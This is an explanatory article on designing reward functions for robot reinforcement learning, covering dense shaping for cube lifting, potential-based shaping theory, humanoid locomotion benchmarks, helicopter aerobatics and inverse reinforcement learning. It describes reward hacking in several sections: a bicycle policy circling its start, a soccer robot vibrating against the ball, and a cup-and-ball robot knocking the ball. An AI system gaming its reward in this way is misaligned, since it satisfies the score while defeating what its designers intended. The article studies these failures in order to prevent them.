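# Reward functions for robots: building them by hand, revising them after failures, and adding human demonstrations

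## What a robot's reward function does and why people write it by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function scores what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the scores. In robotics, an engineer usually writes the reward function by hand, as a few lines of code.

Take an arm with a gripper that must lift a small cube off a table. Twenty times a second, say, the arm's computer reads the *state*: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the cube, the gap between gripper and cube. It then sends an *action*, a command to each motor. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns states into actions, today usually a neural network. After each step the reward function returns a single number, the *reward*, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest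 expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Many algorithms count later rewards for less:

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here E is the average over many attempts, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value when γ is 0.99, and for almost nothing when γ is 0.9. Kober, Bagnell and Peters warn in their 2013 survey, *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, that a low γ produces short-sighted policies and can make a robot's control unstable.

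Training takes many attempts, and real robots are slow, wear out, and need someone to put the cube back. Much of the training therefore happens in simulation. Isaac Lab-Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot simulation software, trains an arm to lift an object to a target position by running 512 simulated scenes at once, which takes about six hours on one graphics card. Engineers then copy the policy onto a physical arm. This step can fail because small errors in the simulated physics add up, and the algorithm will learn a behaviour even if it earns more reward only because of such an error. When Kober and colleagues wrote, few groups had moved a policy from simulation to hardware without losing much of its performance, but this has since become common, especially for walking robots. Simulation also makes rewards easier to write, because the program already has the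 cube's exact position for a formula to use, while on a real table someone has to measure it.

### From a sparse reward to a weighted sum

The obvious reward for lifting the cube is a *sparse reward*, which gives a fixed positive reward when the cube is off the table and zero otherwise. It matches what the designer wants, but the robot often learns nothing from it. An untrained policy moves the arm mostly at random, and a lift requires the gripper to reach the cube, straddle it, close and rise, in that order. Until this happens by chance, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for ranking one policy above another. If one in 100,000 attempts succeeds and each takes five seconds, a single real arm running continuously would need nearly six days to earn its first reward. Kober and colleagues similarly note that a table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match may never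 win one in its working life.

So the designer pays for partial progress as well. Each component of the formula is a *reward term*, each term has a *weight* that sets its importance, and the extra payments are *shaping rewards*. The result is a dense reward, one that changes from moment to moment. The documentation of robosuite, a library of simulated robot tasks, gives both versions for the cube. The sparse one is 2.25 for a lifted cube. The dense one adds up three terms: up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, supplies a formula for the reaching part, and putting the two together gives

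R = (1 − tanh(10d)) + 0.25·g + 1·l

where d is the distance from gripper to cube in metres, g is 1 while the gripper holds the cube, and l is 1 while the cube is off the table. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1, so the first term is 1 at contact, 0.24 at ten centimetres and close to zero at thirty. Even a random twitch near the cube now changes the score.

The reward function gives a higher total for lifting the cube than for stopping beside it, as it should. In an attempt of 100 steps, or five seconds, both behaviours receive the same reward for the first 20 steps, while the arm reaches the cube. If the arm then rests its gripper a centimetre from the cube for the remaining 80 steps, it receives 0.90 a step, a total of 72. If it instead spends 20 steps securing its grip (1.25 each) and 60 holding the cube up (2.25 each), it receives 160.

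But most of a half-trained policy's grabs fail, and a failed grab may knock the cube 20 centimetres away. At that distance the reaching term is worth 0.04 a step, or about 3 for the rest of the attempt. On these figures, grabbing yields more reward on average than hovering only once it succeeds 44% of the time, and a policy that has settled into hovering gets little practice at grabbing.

That threshold depends on the weights. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, another simulated version of the task, gives approach a weight of 1.5 and lifting a weight of 30, alongside other terms and penalties. With those two weights alone, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5%.

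| Reward | Hovering beside the cube | Lifting it | Knocking it away | Success rate at which grabbing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 2.25 when lifted | 0 | 135 | 0 | any above zero |
| Three terms, as above | 72 | 160 | 3 | 44% |
| MotrixLab's approach and lifting weights | 108 | 1,920 | 4 | 5% |

In the post *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum described what looks like the same trap. The standard robot arm had learned to lift, but the user's own robot arm "could only go close but not pick up". The user had changed the robot and removed a reward term, so the failure may have a different cause.

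Designers also subtract penalties from the reward. The *grasp reward* in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of household tasks, penalizes large motor commands, excess hand movement and collisions. Each penalty helps protect the hardware or keep the motion smooth, and each adds a weight that the designer has to set.

### The reward design loop

For a real task, nobody can do this arithmetic in advance, because nobody knows which half-successes the policy will reach. The designer proposes a formula, trains a policy with it, evaluates the result, and revises the formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes this *reward design loop* and records the field's joke name for it, "graduate student descent", after the gradient descent that trains neural networks. If each training run takes six hours, ten revisions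 of a cube-lifting reward take two and a half days of computing.

People accept this because writing down the motor commands for a lift, for every position of the cube, is far harder than writing a formula that detects one. In a 2013 assessment that still holds up, Kober and fellow roboticists grant that a reward is often "dramatically simpler" to specify than the behaviour. But they also list a "Curse of Goal Specification" among the main obstacles to robot learning, alongside the cost of real-world trials and the errors of simulators, and say the problem is often underestimated.

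Engineers can now automate part of this work by having language models write and revise the reward code, or by having other models watch the robot and score it. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 scoring methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They justify these methods by arguing that writing rewards by hand takes more labour with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. They also tested 27 such evaluators on videos of real robots. The best ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out the good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how far along the attempt was more closely than what the robot had achieved, and none gave a warning when the decisive camera view was missing. A hand-written term does not have these weaknesses in simulation, where one line of code can read the cube's height.

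### Reward and fitness

The loop depends on someone judging whether the trained policy is any good, and they can't use the reward function for this. The measure they use instead is called the policy's *fitness*. For the cube, fitness might be the share of 100 test attempts that end with the cube in the air. Isaac Lab-Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation* describes software that trains the policy with dense reward terms for reaching, grasping and lifting, and switches on a separate success condition only after training.

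A robot can earn reward without ever completing its task. An engineer on the blog of Classmethod, a Japanese software company, described training a robot hand in simulation to grip and lift a bottle. The mean reward reached about +0.91, but none of the lifts succeeded. The arm followed the same path wherever the bottle stood, and the hand touched the bottle at the wrong spot, so the bottle slid away or fell over.

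Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the designer's problem into a definition. They were thinking of evolution, which shapes what animals find rewarding, but the definition fits an engineer equally well. Take a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, and a range of environments. Let the agent learn with reward r, call the whole record of what it did h, and let F(h) be the fitness of that record. The best reward function is then

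r* = argmax E[F(h)]

that is, the candidate whose use in training leads, on average, to the highest fitness. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F. And since h depends on how the agent learns, the best reward for one algorithm or one training budget may be the wrong one for another.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness was the number of moments when it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest, which rewarded only fitness itself, did very badly, and many others beat even the best reward function that ignored thirst. The best overall gave a slightly lower reward for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05)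 than for being only hungry (−0.01). With a much larger penalty for thirst, the agent drank too often and ate too little.

In a second experiment, boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

These worlds were small enough for the researchers to try every candidate, whereas a robot engineer may manage a few dozen. Fitness on the grid also took only one line of code, but an engineer often wants something from a robot that is harder to write down, such as a motion that looks safe. The result still supports shaping over rewarding only the desired outcome, because robots have limited time to learn. An agent with unlimited time could have found its way to the water on food rewards alone.

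### Reward hacking

Rewarding something other than the goal can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. This can happen because the algorithm has access only to the scores, not to the intention behind the formula. For example, if the lifting term gave a reward each time the cube left the table, instead of for each moment in the air, a policy could earn the most by repeatedly picking the cube up and dropping it until time ran out.

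Kober and colleagues give a case from their own laboratory. The robot held a toy cup with a ball hanging from it on a 40-centimetre string, and had to swing the ball up and catch it. The first reward depended on the smallest distance between ball and cup. The robot learned to knock the ball against the cup from below or from the side, which is easier than a catch and brings the distance down nearly as far. The researchers then rewrote the formula to pay only at the instant when the ball passes the rim on its way down:

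r = exp(−100·[(x_c − x_b)² + (y_c − y_b)²])

Here x and y are the horizontal positions of the cup (c) and ball (b), and the reward is zero at all other times. A hit from below now earned nothing, but neither did any throw that failed to bring the ball above the rim, so the reward was again sparse for an untrained robot.

A robot can fail because its training got stuck or because its reward function is wrong, and the two faults look alike from outside. The hovering arm in the earlier example is stuck. Its reward function ranks a lift highest, so better weights or more exploration may free it. The arm that lifts and drops the cube has found the maximum of a bad formula, and more training will only make it better at dropping the cube. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a check for this second fault. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, learned policies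 scored well while moving bizarrely. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward. Since no learning algorithm was involved, the fault lay in the formula. *Potential-based shaping* partly protects against this fault. It adds reward for the change in a score assigned to states, which cannot alter which policy is best, but it does not correct a goal that was wrong to begin with.

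### Demonstrations

Kober and Peters overcame the zero rewards with a demonstration. A person guided the robot's arm through a throw, and the robot reproduced the motion. The ball missed the cup by several centimetres, but it now rose above the rim, where the reward was higher for a near miss than for a wide one. After about 75 rounds of practice, the ball regularly went in.

The recorded throw is a *demonstration*. Guiding the arm by hand works only if the motors give way when pushed. In *teleoperation*, a person drives the robot by remote control. With either method, the teacher has to learn what that particular robot can do, and the recording contains commands it can carry out. Motion capture records people moving their own bodies, which is more natural for them, but human and robot arms have different joints and proportions, so researchers often keep only the paths of the hand and the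 object.

The most direct use of demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. Each recorded moment becomes a pair, the state and the action the teacher took in it, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy that outputs the teacher's action for a given state. This needs no reward function. Its weakness is that errors compound once the policy runs by itself, whereas in sorting photographs one mistake has no effect on the next picture. If the gripper comes down a centimetre to the left of every recorded approach, no demonstration covers that state, so the policy's next action is a poor guess that moves the gripper even further from the recorded states. A policy that errs on one step in a hundred completes a 100-step lift without an error only 37% of the time, and its error rate rises after the first error. Kober and colleagues note that this compounding is provable, and that the remedy seems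 to be a teacher who keeps supplying corrections while the learner acts.

Many projects therefore use both methods, cloning first and then reinforcement learning. RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab*, a guide to training robot models in simulation, trains a policy to stack cubes from human recordings until it sometimes succeeds, before starting reinforcement learning. Theory supports this order. Kober and colleagues cite proofs that rough knowledge of which states a good policy visits makes an intractable learning problem tractable. Researchers can also infer a reward function from demonstrations, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

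A demonstration starts the robot's search but also narrows it, because improving a recorded motion step by step tends to produce a similar motion. Kober and colleagues compare this with the high jump. For generations, Olympic athletes refined the styles they had been shown without discovering the Fosbury Flop, the backward leap that nearly everyone adopted after one jumper demonstrated it.

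## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

One of the best-known failures of a shaping reward involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learning program to keep the bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. A hundred times a second, the policy received the angles of the handlebar and the frame, how fast they were changing, and the direction of the goal. It then chose one of nine actions, each combining a push on the handlebar (left, right or none) with a shift of the rider's weight (left, right or none). Controlling a simulated bicycle is harder than it sounds. Cook (2004), who could ride a real one, tried it on a computer and was surprised at how counterintuitive it was.

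A reward for reaching the goal would have been far too sparse for a rider that could not yet stay upright, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the circling "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

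On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and loses those 60 metres during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the metres gained, with no penalty for metres lost, 17 laps give as much reward as riding the whole kilometre, and the bicycle can keep circling for more.

The solution is to penalize the bicycle for moving away from the goal. Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, trained policies for the same bicycle with a shaping reward of 1% of the net change in its distance to the goal, in metres, so the penalty for moving away equalled the reward for moving the same distance closer. They added a similar term for changes in how far the bicycle leaned. A rider acting at random soon leaned too far to recover, so they stopped each training ride after 20 steps, or a fifth of a second.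 After training on 5,000 such rides, the policies reached the goal in about 95% of test rides, usually after little more than a kilometre.

Success with the better reward also depended on the learning algorithm and the discount factor. When Lagoudakis and Parr repeated the experiment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the bicycle never reached the goal. They also tried a discount factor of zero, which means only the next reward counts, and the bicycle crashed in every trial.

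A soccer robot is the second classic case. Its designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for reaching the ball. Parr (2024) says in the lecture *Shaping* that the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score. In both cases, the policy had learned to repeat a cycle of states that produced a net gain in reward each time.

### Potential-based shaping

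Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward and identified a form that rules them out. The designer assigns a score Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The theorem has two halves. If the shaping reward has this form, every policy that is best with it is also best without it, and the reverse. If it has any other form, there is some environment in which it makes an inferior policy the best one.

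The first half follows from adding up the shaping rewards over an attempt, discounting each by the usual power of γ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential in the middle cancels in this way, and after T steps only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

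If the attempt goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and so does the first term, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the attempt ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the shaping adds −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Under the second half of the theorem, the guaranteed form is the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. Designers usually know a good deal about it, so other forms can also work. The three-term reward for lifting a cube, for example, does not have the guaranteed form but still ranks a lift highest.

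A loop of three states shows the difference. States A, B and C are 30, 20 and 10 metres from the goal. From C the bicycle can ride on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the ride, or turn back to A. The progress reward is 1 for every ten metres gained and 0 for metres lost. The potential is Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(C) = 2, with zero at the goal because the ride ends there. The discount factor is 0.99.

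| Move | With the progress reward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.99 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.98 |
| C back to A | 0 | −2 |
| C to the goal | 1 + 10 = 11 | −2 + 10 = 8 |
| **Return from circling forever** | **67.0** | **0** |
| **Return from riding to the goal** | **12.8** | **9.8** |

The progress reward makes circling worth five times as much as reaching the goal. When the potential is used instead, the lap comes to 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.99² × 2 = 0, and the ride to the goal is worth 9.8, the same as without shaping.

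The same change would remove the incentive to hover beside the cube. If the reaching and grasping terms served as potentials, the arm would receive the reaching reward once, on the way in, and nothing for staying there. Its total reward for an attempt would be no lower if it knocked the cube away than if it left the cube on the table. Trying to grab the cube would then yield more reward on average than hovering at any success rate above zero, instead of only above 44%.

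### How much it can speed up learning

The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns, and faster learning is the reason for shaping. Ng and colleagues tested speed on grids where an agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The agent received a reward of -1 for each step, and a fifth of its moves went in an unintended direction. Their potential was a rough estimate of the reward still to come, calculated by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 and making the result negative. They reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time.

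They chose this potential because the ideal one is the *optimal value function*, the return that the best policy would collect starting from each state. With it, the best action in a state earns a total reward of zero on average and every other action earns less, so the next reward is enough to identify the best action. Laud (2004) calls the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its worth the "reward horizon", and argues in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping speeds up learning by shortening this delay. However, if a designer already knew the optimal value function, there would be little left to learn.

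In 2003, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing a learner's initial Q-values. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the return that will follow. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose Q-values start out higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Given the same experiences, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts, so their Q-values in a state always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action. The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' Q-values, so the two learners also behave alike.

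On this account, potential-based shaping amounts to a first guess at the values. The learner saves time if the guess is good but has to unlearn it if it is bad. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a bad guess may keep the learner from finding that policy. Wiewiora warns that if the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

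Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even the ideal potential can fail in practice. They gave it to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid. When the Q-values all started at 1 or all at −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. When they started at zero, it found one quickly. With a starting value of 1, each action the agent tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try them all. With −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which corrects the mismatch with the starting Q-values but can distort the reward for finishing.

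The equivalence is exact for learners that keep a table of values. A robot's policy usually involves neural networks, though, and presetting a network's outputs to a chosen function is harder than adding a term to the reward, which takes one line of code. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might keep some advantage in continuous problems like these. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites later proofs that certain shaping rewards speed up algorithms that learn a model of their environment.

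### Why roboticists seldom use the guaranteed form

Most successful robot learning has used *direct* shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in a good state, as the cube reward does. One reason is that designers often want a term to change the best policy. For example, a penalty on motor torque is meant to rule out a violent movement that would otherwise score highest. If the penalty were written in potential form, that movement would still score highest. Rewards for walking robots commonly have a dozen terms, because no single term covers everything the designer cares about.

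Discounting causes a second difficulty. Lagoudakis and Parr's bicycle advances about 2.8 centimetres per step. If its potential is the number of metres covered so far and γ is 0.99, a step forward from a potential of 10 earns 0.99 × 10.028 − 10, or about −0.07. Every step forward earns a negative shaping reward once the bicycle has covered three metres. Standing still or riding back earns even less, so the theorem holds, but a learner that has just started receives a negative reward for progress. Müller and Kudenko show that, in general, when the potential Φ(s) is positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. Robots make many small movements per second, so their improvements often fall below this threshold.

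Simulators usually end an attempt after a fixed time, and the potential has to drop to zero then too, even if the robot is still moving well.

Designers have other ways to keep a robot from collecting reward by going in circles. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a small humanoid whose reward gives a goal a weight of 1,000 and velocity towards the ball a weight of 0.05. The robot would have to move towards the ball at one metre per second for 20,000 steps to earn as much as it does by scoring once. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) rewards a robot for its velocity towards a target, which is negative when the robot moves away. The sum of that velocity over time is the robot's net progress towards the target, so a full circle earns nothing if discounting is ignored. This makes the reward close to a potential-based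 one.

### Testing it on a running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and potential-based shaping on a harder problem than a grid, training a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds of up to about 3.5 metres per second. The policy controlled the ten leg joints while the arms stayed fixed. Training used 4,096 copies of the robot at once and took about half an hour.

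The researchers first tuned a baseline reward that rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate and penalised jerky commands, high torques and falls. They then added three shaping terms, which rewarded keeping the torso upright, the torso 0.6 metres above the ground, and the legs straight and symmetrical. One version added these terms directly, and another added them in potential form. The researchers trained each version and the baseline alone ten times, then compared all the policies on the baseline reward so that no version could score well just through its own shaping terms.

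All three reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. Potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, a gain that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. But its ten runs were more consistent, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline.

The larger difference appeared when the researchers varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Increasing the weight of a direct term improved the policy's score on that term but made it run worse. The upright term did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway. The same changes to potential-based terms did far less damage. For someone revising a reward by hand, this robustness may matter more than speed, since a badly chosen weight is less likely to waste a training run.

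Even at the tuned weights, the direct terms influenced the policy more strongly. The directly shaped robot ran with its body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based one averaged 0.639 metres. The direct version also followed the commanded speed most closely, but its total baseline reward was lower.

One result does not fit the theory neatly. With the baseline reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. A true potential-based term cannot change which gait is best. The baseline runs may have become stuck in an inferior gait that shaping helped the others to avoid. But the researchers had also departed from the guaranteed form. Including γ in the shaping terms made training unstable, so they left it out and paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can be rewritten as

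Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term has the guaranteed form, and the remainder is a direct reward for being in a good state, with a weight of 0.01 when γ is 0.99. This remainder has a small effect. In the three-state loop, it raises the return from circling forever from 0 to about 1, compared with 67 for the progress reward. The experiment therefore tested a reward similar but not identical to the theorem's, on one simulated robot.

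*Distillation-PPO* (2025), a later paper on another training method for humanoids, says the approach makes weights easier to tune, but that relying on the reward function alone can still produce unnatural movement.

Results were more mixed in *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. A language model compared pairs of recorded movements for speed tracking, stability and smoothness, and a neural network learned from those comparisons to score each state. The robot's reward was the change in that score from one step to the next. Using the score itself as the reward led to slower learning and worse final performance on all four terrains. But learning often stalled early or became unstable when the researchers used step-to-step changes as the reward in two rival methods, one with a reward written as code by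 a language model and the other with a network trained on single overall judgments. They suspect that those methods' original rewards were poorly structured.

The theorem is of little use here, because there is no underlying task reward to preserve. If Chen and colleagues had used the exact form, with γ, every policy starting from the same state would have had the same return, and the robot would have had nothing to learn. They left γ out too, so the small remainder, (1 − γ) times the score, determines how policies rank. Apart from effects at the end of an attempt, that ranking is the same as if they had used the score itself as the reward. The improvement therefore came from faster and more reliable learning, the benefit that Jeon and colleagues had found to be marginal on the humanoid.

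## Helicopter aerobatics learned from a pilot's flights

A recording of someone balancing a pole shows both how the person moved and how the pole responded. Schaal tested which parts of a reinforcement learner benefit from such a recording in *Learning From Demonstration* (1997). He used demonstrations to initialize the policy, the *value function* (the learner's estimate of future return from each state) and the *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

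The first task was a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build up speed, then stop it upright. Schaal provided five successful demonstrations. A learner that started with a policy copied from them could swing the pendulum up at once, but took as long as an untaught learner to balance it at the top. Fitting only the value function or only the model to the demonstrations made learning no faster. A value function has to be accurate over the whole range of states, and the five demonstrations covered little of that range.

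The model became useful once the learner used it for practice. After each trial on the pendulum, Schaal ran five more with the model's predictions in place of the pendulum. A learner whose model came from the demonstrations then needed only two or three trials on the pendulum itself to swing it up and keep it there.

Schaal then moved to a robot arm. A person balanced a pole for 30 seconds in front of the arm's two cameras. Using a model learned from this recording, the arm learned to balance a pole reliably in a single trial, compared with 10 to 20 without a demonstration. The method worked with many different poles and with demonstrations from anyone in the laboratory.

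Copying the person's policy would have been harder. People balancing a pole rely partly on information that a camera cannot record, and they react with a delay, so a rule fitted to their visible movements may well let the pole fall. But the pole tips over in the same way whether a person or a robot is holding it. Images reached the robot about 0.12 seconds late, so the model was also used to predict where the pole had moved in the meantime.

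### A flight model from the pilot's data

Schaal's learners used reward functions that were already specified, but Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and others at Stanford also used demonstrations to set parts of the reward. Between 2006 and 2010 they taught radio-controlled helicopters, about 1.35 metres long, to perform aerobatics. According to *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, an overview of the project, the team derived the dynamics model, the path to follow and the reward settings from an expert's flights.

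The model came first, because a helicopter that learns by trial and error in the air will crash. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, fitted simple equations to recorded flights. The one for rolling sideways, for example, is

change in roll rate = B·(roll rate) + C·(sideways control) + D

plus random noise. B describes how quickly the air damps the roll, C how strongly the control acts, and D a constant offset. For flips and rolls, five minutes of data were enough, with the pilot moving each control through its range. All of it came from upright flight, since the sensors were less accurate upside down. The model still applied to inverted flight because its equations describe forces relative to the helicopter's own body and treat gravity separately.

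The researchers then computed a policy that worked in simulation and tried it on the helicopter. If it flew badly, they added the new flight data to the model and repeated the process. They never needed more than three rounds. Every test flight was an attempt to fly well, whereas standard exploration algorithms of the time would have sent the helicopter into states that the model described poorly, to learn about them.

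### The reward and its 24 weights

The reward was a sum of squared penalties:

r = −(w₁f₁² + w₂f₂² + … + w₂₄f₂₄²)

Some of the features f measured how far the helicopter was from its target position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. Others measured the size of the control commands, the change in each command since the previous step, and the orientation error accumulated over time. Sums of squares suit the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering that computes the best policy directly from the model, so the learner doesn't have to find it by trying actions.

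The researchers added several of these terms in response to failures. The first policies switched the controls rapidly between low and high values, so they added the penalty on control changes. This penalty worked for circling manoeuvres but interfered with flips, which need fast control movements, so they planned the whole sequence of commands in advance and penalized only unplanned changes. The term for accumulated heading error dealt with wind and faults in the model, both of which left the helicopter persistently pointing the wrong way. Without it, heading errors in the circling manoeuvres reached 20 to 40 degrees and the policies often failed completely. A similar term for position brought no benefit and, at higher weights, often made the helicopter unstable.

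This left 24 weights to set, which meant deciding, for example, how many degrees of tilt were as bad as a metre of drift. A pilot makes this trade-off in every flight but can't state it as a number.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer such weights from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea and tested it on simulated driving. They wrote that they could both drive but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well.

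Their method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a car, the features φ might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. Adding up each feature over an attempt, with the usual discounting, gives the policy's *feature expectations*, or feature totals:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same totals earn the same return whatever the weights. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return differs from the expert's by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values add up to 1 or less. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward.

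To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between weights and policies:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights that put the expert's return furthest ahead of the best policy found so far.
3. Stop if this lead is close to zero.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose a driver spends 30% of the time in the middle lane, 70% in the right lane and none in the left. The only features are the three lanes, and the car can choose any of them. If we ignore discounting and rescale the weights for readability, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

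| Round | Weights (left, middle, right) | Best policy for those weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | always left (chosen arbitrarily) |
| 1 | −1, 0.3, 0.7 | always right |
| 2 | −1, 2, −1 | always middle |
| 3 | no weights put the driver ahead | stop |

In the third round, a mixture of the policies already found matches the driver's totals by keeping right on 70% of trips and staying in the middle on the other 30%. The last weights the learner computed give the middle lane the highest reward, although the driver preferred the right. Those weights helped find a missing policy but are weak evidence of what the driver wanted. The mixture also doesn't account for why the driver changed lanes. If the driver moved to the middle to pass slower cars, the learner will copy this only if some feature records the traffic ahead.

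In the driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng used 15 features, five for which lane or shoulder the car was in and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style. All five policies resembled the demonstrations, including those of dangerous driving.

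| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last weight misrepresents the driver. It makes the learned reward slightly higher for hitting cars, but the driver was indifferent to collisions and hit cars only because they were in the way.

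Abbeel and Ng also compared the method with direct imitation, on a grid of 16,384 squares. The imitator repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee depends on how many features the reward has, not on the size of the grid. In the lecture slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge describes a later use on a four-legged robot, with a reward of 25 features. The teacher only had to mark a route for the body and about 20 good footholds on a simple practice board, rather than demonstrate a whole walk, for the robot to learn a reward for rougher ground.

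### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose another driver never leaves the right lane. Weights of (0, 0, 1) for the left, middle and right lanes explain this behaviour, and so do (0, 5, 6) and (5, 0, 6). A reward of zero everywhere fits too, since it makes every policy equally good. No amount of driving on the same open road can distinguish between these rewards. But if roadworks close the right lane, a car using the second set of weights will move to the middle lane, while one using the third will move to the left.

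Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, much as step 2 of the later algorithm does. This gives a single reward, though not necessarily the right one. Potential-based shaping adds to the ambiguity because it changes the reward without changing the best policy. A related problem is that many policies can match the expert's totals. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe as the most popular form in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chooses the most random of these policies.

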